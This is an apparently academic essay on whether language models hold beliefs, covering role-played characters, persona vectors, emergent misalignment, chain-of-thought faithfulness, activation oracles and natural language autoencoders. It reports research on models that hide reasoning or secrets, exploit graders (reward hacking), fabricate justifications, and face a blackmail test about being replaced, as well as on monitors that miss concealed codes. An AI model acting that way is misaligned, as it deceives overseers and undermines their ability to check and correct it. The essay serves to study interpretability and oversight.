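Keeling and Street think that many characters have minds. They start from Dennett's standard, on which a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is an efficient way to predict what it does. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck makes a friend of Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. Chuck could predict everything Wilson does from the wind, without attributing beliefs to it. If Chuck's brother were also washed ashore, and the two men had to predict separately what Wilson would think of a plan, nothing about Wilson would make their answers agree. But if two users make different predictions about what a chatbot would think, they can ask it, and its reply will show that at least one of them was wrong.

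Being predictable in this way isn't quite enough for a character to have a mind of its own. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard called Cadenza. You could predict the game by crediting both the players and their characters with beliefs, but crediting only the players is enough, because Roberta knows what the Queen is like and wants to play her well. This account is simpler, and it also explains why Callum might stop the game to complain that Roberta has gone out of character, which the Queen's beliefs can't explain. So the Queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street think chatbot characters differ from the Queen because a network without a mind plays them, rather than a person like Roberta.

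That may be true of the Assistant, but it doesn't seem true of Gordon. If you tell the chatbot to stop role-playing, the Assistant returns and says that the Earth is round. An observer who knows that the Assistant is playing a flat-earther can predict both what Gordon says and what happens when the role-play stops. By Keeling and Street's own test, Gordon is in the Queen's position and the Assistant is in Roberta's. They also doubt whether an instruction as thin as "You are a pirate" produces enough psychology to count as a mind.

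A network never trained as an assistant could write the same words while continuing a novel. No Assistant would be playing Gordon, so Gordon would have a better claim to be the believer, unless the novel's implied author is a better candidate. The sentence "The Earth is flat" could therefore express the Assistant's pretence in one setting and Gordon's belief in the other.

All of this depends on Dennett's standard, which Keeling and Street assume but don't defend. Anyone who thinks a belief requires the right kind of internal state will want to examine the network's internal workings, since Ned Block's giant lookup table would answer just as reliably without having such a state.

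### A separate thinker for each conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread, rather than to the abstract model or any particular piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and for home. Similarly, one network supports millions of threads, and what you say in one isn't available in the others.

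Chalmers says these entities have at least *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that the Earth is round if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes this. The prefix lets people discuss what a chatbot's beliefs are without first agreeing on whether they are real.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this notion applies to too many systems. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real desires. They probably will, but in the meantime the notion still separates the two systems fairly well, because ELIZA's one quasi-desire predicts very little beyond its next question.

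Counting threads and counting characters can give different results when a conversation changes abruptly. Suppose a user's trick prompt turns a polite Assistant into a foul-mouthed one. Keeling and Street suggest that a new character may have replaced the old one, as when a brain injury changes someone's personality. The thread continues, so on Chalmers's view there is still one entity, now behaving very differently. An inspector's answer to whether "it" still intends to keep the user's secret could therefore depend on which account the inspector uses, even though both start from the same transcript.

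For Gordon, the two accounts mostly agree. The thread includes your request for a flat-earther, and its behaviour as a whole makes most sense if it has the quasi-belief that the Earth is round and is pretending otherwise. This would change if the model stayed in character whatever you said, or began to rely on a flat Earth when planning a flight for you. Chalmers distinguishes a model that plays a role from one that has realised it, and some research on training is relevant to where the difference lies.

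### Does training leave one character in charge?

According to Marks and colleagues' *persona selection model*, a network learns to portray a huge range of characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, understanding the chatbot is mostly a matter of understanding the Assistant. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* acknowledges that even the people who shape this character don't fully know who it is.

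The theory accounts for some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody trains a chatbot to say this, but a network that bases its shopkeeper character on human shopkeepers might well have the character talk as if it had a body and clothes.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 work Marks and colleagues summarise, looked for such characters in the activations. They compared a model's activations when it showed a trait with its activations when it didn't:

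v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The result is a *persona vector*, a direction for a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations makes the model show more of the trait. Prompts, examples and training data can strengthen or weaken a trait by moving the activations along the same direction. The vector for evil breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so even a character trait can be a compound of other features, depending on the dictionary of features used to decompose it.

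Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters, with the Assistant at one end, near helpful professionals. Pushing a model's activations toward the other end made it answer as if it were not an AI. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, shifted the activations that way without any intervention. The same direction exists in models before they are trained as assistants. Training gives a model a default character, but a long conversation can still move the model away from it.

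Narrow training can also change the default character. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests starts to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. Training on the same code doesn't cause this wider change if the requests openly ask for insecure code. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of this effect and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

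Even if a network had a single default character, it could still be unclear whose knowledge an answer reflects. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob for that question, in which case the answer is misleading even though neither character lied. Alice would know who won the 2022 World Cup and Bob wouldn't, so you could find out which happened by asking about it next, before the network has a reason to switch back.

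### Darwin's ether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a network represents as true. They used 15 characters, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of some period. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

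They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and rescaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

score = (reading − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the character's false beliefs moved towards 1. They also inserted each false claim as the model's own reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the next reply maintained the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

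They got the models into character in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the person. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, character training, taught the model to prefer the character's answers to its own, then trained it on the character's reflections about himself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment and tested these on other kinds of false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

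| Training | Move towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models for details such as their names and birthplaces, 98.4 per cent of the answers were in character, compared with 100 per cent for models given only a prompt. But neither fine-tuning nor prompting changed the truth readings much. After fine-tuning, claims that the character would have believed averaged 0.43, still below the midpoint, while claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86.

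The probe's readings did shift in favour of the false claims that the character would have believed, compared with the false claims he would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters, with either the prompt or the fine-tuning. The network seems to represent something about Darwin's point of view while still mostly representing the ether as a mistake. This is close to what Andreas expected and to the first row of Gordon's table.

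Emergent misalignment produced a larger change. A truth probe trained on the misaligned Llama pointed about 55 degrees away from one trained on the original, so the researchers used a separate probe for each model. The original probe showed a shift at least as large, so the new probes probably did not create the effect. The misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions, so someone judging by its ordinary conversation would probably have thought it less changed than the model that insisted it was Darwin.

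The sizes of the shifts aren't strictly comparable, because the misaligned models were tested on different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes might detect how coherent or likely a statement is, and they use "belief" only as a convenient label. The contrast with role-play is still informative, because a fluent performance of Darwin should make Darwin's opinions sound likely too.

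### When naming the believer is enough

The question "Does the model believe that the Earth is flat?" is mostly ambiguous. If Gordon resembles Sturgeon and colleagues' prompted characters, the network represents the claim as false, Gordon holds it true, and the Assistant would deny it. These descriptions are compatible, just as Roberta can like bards while the Queen hates them, so this isn't a case of indeterminacy. People can agree on what Gordon would say and what the probe would detect while disagreeing about whether he is a real believer or make-believe.

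Sometimes a character's opinion seems indeterminate only because the character doesn't have one yet. Suppose you ask Gordon whether the Moon is flat as well, and nobody has mentioned the Moon before. If you regenerate his reply several times, he may say yes in some versions and no in others. A real pilot with his views would probably already have an opinion, but Gordon has none until the model writes one, and then he has it for as long as the text remains.

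The character-trained Darwin is a harder case because the evidence conflicts even when we specify the thinker as one set of weights in one conversation. The model stands by Darwin's errors 62 per cent of the time and usually reasons from them, yet its truth readings have moved only an eighth of the way from false to true. A better probe might find the belief stored elsewhere, which would make this a case of underdetermination. But if better probes give the same result, someone who defines belief by behaviour will say that the model mostly believes in the ether, someone who defines it by internal representation will say that it mostly doesn't, and no further measurement of the model would show that either has the wrong idea of belief.

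The boundary between one character and another can also be indeterminate. Keeling and Street treat gradual change as one character developing, as a child grows into an adult, and sudden change as a possible replacement. Some conversations fall between these cases. Suppose the Assistant becomes a little stranger with each of two hundred messages, and at some point promises never to mention the user's divorce, but later does. Two inspectors could agree on every activation and on what every message meant, and still disagree about whether the character who broke the promise is the one who made it.

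## Can a model's thoughts be put into words and checked?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector can read this *chain of thought*, but it may leave out whatever led to the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

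The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

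These models are now old, and Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. When a model needs the text to reach its answer, as a Hangman host needs its notes, the text is more likely to show a reader what influenced the answer.

Even if a model wrote out all of its reasoning, the reasoning could be hard to understand. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep a model using words in their ordinary senses. A model could come to write "check the boat" whenever it was about to check a remainder, which would confuse readers without making its answers any worse.

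### Asking questions about activations

Some researchers have tried to get descriptions of a model's thoughts directly from its activations. A probe can only be used to answer the one question it was trained on, but an *activation oracle* is a language model that takes activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles from copies of the models they wanted to inspect.

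They run the original model on some text and record an activation, v. The oracle then gets a prompt with a placeholder symbol and a question, such as whether the text is positive. When the oracle processes the placeholder, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activation, h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v/‖v‖ is the direction of v, and multiplying it by the length of h keeps the added vector at a normal size. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the original model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the task is to give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

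Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a particular word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. The prompts didn't contain the word, so the oracle couldn't have copied it.

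An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the same game, and they were right on 17 to 65 per cent of samples. One oracle, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", gave its confidence as 100 per cent both when it answered correctly and when it didn't. Torrielli and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question twenty times, with some randomness, and counting how often the most common answer came back. This gave 75 per cent for the oracle's right answer and 10 per cent for its wrong one. The confidence figures that the oracles wrote themselves were no use for any of the four, and one oracle gave higher figures on average when it was wrong.

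Scoring each of the twenty possible words directly worked even better, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of possible answers. Repeating the question doesn't need a list, but it measures only whether an oracle's answers are consistent, and an oracle with a systematic error could give the same wrong answer twenty times.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes such a blind spot in oracles trained on activations from models that were hiding a word. For one group of models, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 per cent. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them and they had learned not to report it. An oracle's failure to mention a secret is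 therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

### Into words and back again

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which need neither questions nor known answers. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs each activation from a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

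It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the one under inspection. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training tries to make the average squared distance between them small:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

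FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy writes nonsense, because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 truncated pieces of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cutoff. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

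In the main stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training reinforces the ones that let the reconstructor recover the activation well. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from straying far from the style of the warm start. The final scores for the three Claude models in the study were between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbaliser's writing became garbled while the score went up. To check whether the finished verbalisers used a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information wasn't in the exact wording or order.

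### Rabbit, mouse and house

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the rhyme planning that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times. It also quoted lines that weren't in the poem.

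To test whether the model was planning to use "rabbit", the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activation at the line break:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited description didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues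 had located the planning.

This is good evidence that the model's state at the line break affects how the next line ends, but weaker evidence that the edit replaced one plan with another. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so a model still planning a rhyme would be unlikely to produce either. The edit may just have made the model more likely to mention mice.

To address this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an edit that didn't name the output they wanted. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random push. However, small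 changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

They took the result as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the edit might work like an extra instruction that even numbers lose points. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

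The objection is fair, but further tests could narrow the possibilities. A researcher could steer the model in the same way and ask it to predict the score for 42. It should predict a penalty if steering had changed how the model represented the rule, but still predict a reward if steering had only made odd numbers more likely. It would be harder to tell whether the model believed the rule or merely represented it, and this would require the kinds of evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

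### Suspecting a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention that it might be in a test. But a description from the verbaliser included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

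Nobody can look up what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of suspicion changed when suspicion should change. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if the description of any of them referred to a test.

- They compared tests with ordinary use. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as suspicious in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never expressed any suspicion. Among ordinary programming sessions, 2 out of 50 counted as suspicious.
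- They took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and those for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. One chemistry exam question became a casual message from somebody in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

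Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would pass the same checks. This is a strong objection to the comparison with ordinary use and to the rewritten prompts, which both involve changes of style. It is less convincing against the second check, since the researchers got that push from a statement about testing. But the push could have brought up the topic of tests without making the model believe it was in one. Both programming sessions that counted as suspicious were conversations about designing tests. As with "kill" and "humans", an inspector can't tell what attitude the model has towards a concept just by finding it.

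The measure also misses things. In the blackmail test, it found suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model expressed it in. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. But even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion, the descriptions didn't mention it.

### A verbaliser trained on falsehoods

A verbaliser is first trained on Claude's guesses about another model's thoughts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a July 2026 experiment that tested what happens when those guesses are wrong. The experimenters used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and trained one verbaliser in the usual way. For a second, they told Claude to work out which features of each text a model would use, and then to write something related but false. Given an advertisement for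 a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

Both verbalisers then received the same reconstruction training. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the verbalisers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, and noted that this doesn't establish whether it is true of the model's processing.

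| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbaliser trained on falsehoods eventually scored nearly as well on reconstruction as the normal verbaliser, though almost everything it wrote was still false. The normal verbaliser also became less truthful as its reconstruction score improved.

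Training did remove material that didn't help the reconstructor. In another version, Claude ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but dropped it within 100 steps of reconstruction training. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, 9 per cent of the verbaliser's descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. An irrelevant opinion takes up space without helping to identify the activation, whereas a false description can help if it is false in a regular way.

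The two verbalisers look rather like Quine's rival translation manuals, because they disagreed about a text yet did about equally well at reconstruction across many texts. The text was about exercise and broke off at "manual exer". One verbaliser described marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, and the other described a book.

But Quine's manuals are supposed to fit all the evidence, whereas these verbalisers only scored similarly on one test. Anyone who reads the text can see that it doesn't describe a book. The false descriptions fail once the experimenters use evidence the score leaves out, so this is a case of underdetermination.

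The verbalisers' scores may also have come from something the two descriptions agreed on. Both correctly gave the last fragment as "exer". Claude nearly always quoted the end of a text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs hardly mattered. A verbaliser that the experimenters trained on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67. If the scores depend mostly on the last token, the rest of the two descriptions may be mostly padding rather than rival translations.

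Each verbaliser also had its own reconstructor, which could learn that verbaliser's code. If a verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese" for Latin American subjects, its reconstructor could learn what the word stood for. The descriptions would be false in ordinary English but could still be decoded reliably, and the two verbalisers would only be using different words for the same thing.

It isn't clear how far the result applies to larger models. In Anthropic's own evaluation of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, as were 24 per cent of claims about details. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than either small verbaliser's. A high score is therefore a poor guide to truth when comparing verbalisers for different models.

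### Why the score can't see the code

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a code of this kind. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that swaps each possible description for another, in such a way that the swap can be undone. For instance, σ might exchange "Texas" and "France" wherever they appear. Now make a new pair that writes and reads in the swapped language:

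V′(h) = σ(V(h))

R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z))

The new pair recovers exactly the same activation as the old one, because

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Both pairs therefore have identical reconstruction scores, but an English speaker who reads the new descriptions will think that Dallas has brought up France. The argument resembles the one about the shuffled cities, with reconstruction scores in place of truth values.

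The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not that training produces them. Denamganaï looked for private codes by swapping reconstructors between verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. If a verbaliser relied on a private code, its own reconstructor should work better on its descriptions than the other model's reconstructor. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did somewhat better than Qwen's, so Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor may have developed a partly private code.

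Denamganaï also found that both verbalisers' descriptions were little help in telling true accounts of a conversation from slightly altered ones, a problem that a private language doesn't explain. For each of about 90 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false versions with one or two details changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge, also a language model, then tried to pick the true account. Its score could range from 0, if it did no better than with a description of the wrong conversation, to 100 per cent, if it was always right. The judge scored 92 to 100 per cent with the transcript, but with only the verbaliser's description it scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma.

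Readers of the descriptions did much better at telling which of several conversations an account was about. A verbaliser might be good at one task and bad at the other because its training rewards a description for helping to recover one activation, without any check on whether the same description would fit a false account equally well.

### Useful descriptions with false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mixture in four verbalisers that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the verbalisers' claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model that saw only a description could pick the real continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real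 name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could still learn from the description that the text is about someone's real name.

Researchers call these invented details *confabulations*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues later trained verbalisers on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so both results may be right. If better reconstruction required truer claims, one would expect confabulation to fall, but neither study found that it did.

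Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but false claims on a related subject mattered more than unrelated false claims. Suppose a text mentions a Korean dynasty, and the verbaliser names a king who isn't in the text. The king's name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is what you would expect if a claim raises the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is true.

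The score can also fail to reward a true and informative description, as Lek and colleagues show. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

The description "horizontal" narrows four possible directions to two, right and left. These average to (0, 0), so they don't favour any direction. For any guess u of length 1, the squared distance from an activation h is 2 − 2h·u, which averages 2 over right and left. Without the description, the average over all four directions is also 2. A verbaliser that correctly halved the possibilities would therefore score no better than one that gave no description.

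Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noise makes right and up hard to tell apart, "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor, and the verbaliser gets credit for it. In Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 per cent to a still high 61 per cent, while leaving the descriptions about as useful.

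Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones in the verbaliser's descriptions. The descriptions became substantially more accurate when they used this reward for a short final stage of training, but when they used it throughout, the verbaliser became vague and started to hedge.

All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. People most want to verify claims about the model's processing, such as that it is planning a rhyme or suspects a test. A verbaliser could be accurate about the text and still wrong about these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true in their tests. But a verbaliser would also repeat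 a habitual mistake, and those tests covered only claims about the text.

### What the descriptions draw on

A verbaliser might not describe the model's thoughts at all. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, so a verbaliser could roughly reconstruct the text and then comment on it, as any language model could. Models trained to hide a word provide a test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in twelve such models, verbalisers named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The researchers had trained these verbalisers on the original models, before anyone taught the models a secret. Reconstructing the text wouldn't explain how the verbalisers named the word, since the models had learned never to say it.

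Another test uses activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies, much as "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" might give "Rome". The verbalisers mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. They had no passage to rewrite, so they must have been responding to the activation.

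Verbalisers can still add conclusions of their own. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was more accurate when it read a verbaliser's descriptions of the model's own activations than when it read the essays. They take this as evidence that the model had knowledge it couldn't report when asked. But a verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could have correctly worked out the writer's native language from clues in the activations even if Qwen3-8B never had.

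Verbalisers do badly at explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint caused a model's answer, which he checked by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of it. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the first 100 steps of training. They suggest that the activations might contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe makes this less likely, at least for the models he studied, because it found the information that the verbaliser left out.

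### Reconstruction, intervention and agreement

Šekrst and Geld give an example of how a description can be partly false and still allow a good reconstruction. Suppose a verbaliser writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second could then be false without lowering the score, and so could a claim that the model was guessing the reader's social class. Reconstruction can establish that a description, together with that reconstructor, carries enough information to pick out a state, but not that the state does what the description claims.

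An intervention can test this directly. If the state is a decision to soften bad news, weakening it should make the model blunter about bad news but barely change a letter of congratulation. The model's output could contradict a false account of the state. But the intervention has to distinguish the account from its rivals, which the change from "rabbit" to "mouse" didn't do very well. It should also resemble something that happens in the model normally, since a strong enough intervention can change the output in ways that reveal little about the model's usual processing.

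Agreement between methods is useful when the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the calculator. The researchers then traced the features that contributed to the answer, and found that one for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the calculator and outweighed the one for numbers ending in 92. This second method didn't rely on the verbaliser's English, so the agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than twenty similar answers from a single method would be.

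Evidence from outside the network can be even better. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. The finding confirms a surprising prediction that the descriptions had helped to produce, though it doesn't prove that each description was accurate.

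Šekrst and Geld point out that checks like these are hardest to find for hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI auditors with a verbaliser could discover the model's motive to exploit these flaws without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. A verbaliser trained at a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

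The researchers could grade the auditors' reports because they knew which motive the model had learned. Nobody has that knowledge about a model that acquired a goal by accident, but an auditor could still test the verbaliser's account by using it to make a prediction. If the model adds chocolate to a recipe to get a higher score from a scoring system, then convincing it that the system now penalises chocolate should change the recipe.

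## What should verification aim at if some thoughts are indeterminate?

Suppose that a company has trained a model to write recipes, using a grader program that gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model adds chocolate more often when the prompt suggests that the grader will score the result. This could mean that the model wants the grader's approval, that it is playing a character who wants approval, or that it only represents what the grader rewards and writes accordingly. After months of testing, an auditor finds that all three descriptions still fit all her evidence. The company wants to release the model and asks her what she has verified.

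She could have been aiming at any of five things.

| Aim | What counts as success | How determinate the thoughts must be | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full log of beliefs and goals | Every important entry is correct | Very, since each entry needs one correct attitude, content and owner | Little, if anyone could produce it |
| Claims true on every acceptable interpretation | No acceptable interpretation makes the claim false | Only as far as the interpretations agree | Any motive they disagree about |
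| Causal claims | Changing the cause changes the output as claimed | The cause must be definite, but it need not be a belief | Why the model responds to that cause |
| Predictions of behaviour | The model does what the auditor predicted under stated conditions | Hardly at all | Conditions that nobody stated |
| Recorded commitments | The record comes before the action and controls it | Not at all, because the record supplies what is definite | Whatever the model doesn't record |

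### A log of every thought

Chalmers has the most ambitious proposal. A *thought logging* system would take the facts about a network's computation, together with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log comes from a game of chess and has four entries, roughly as follows:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgement, with 80 per cent confidence | Moving the queen to f8 will win it |
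| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 |

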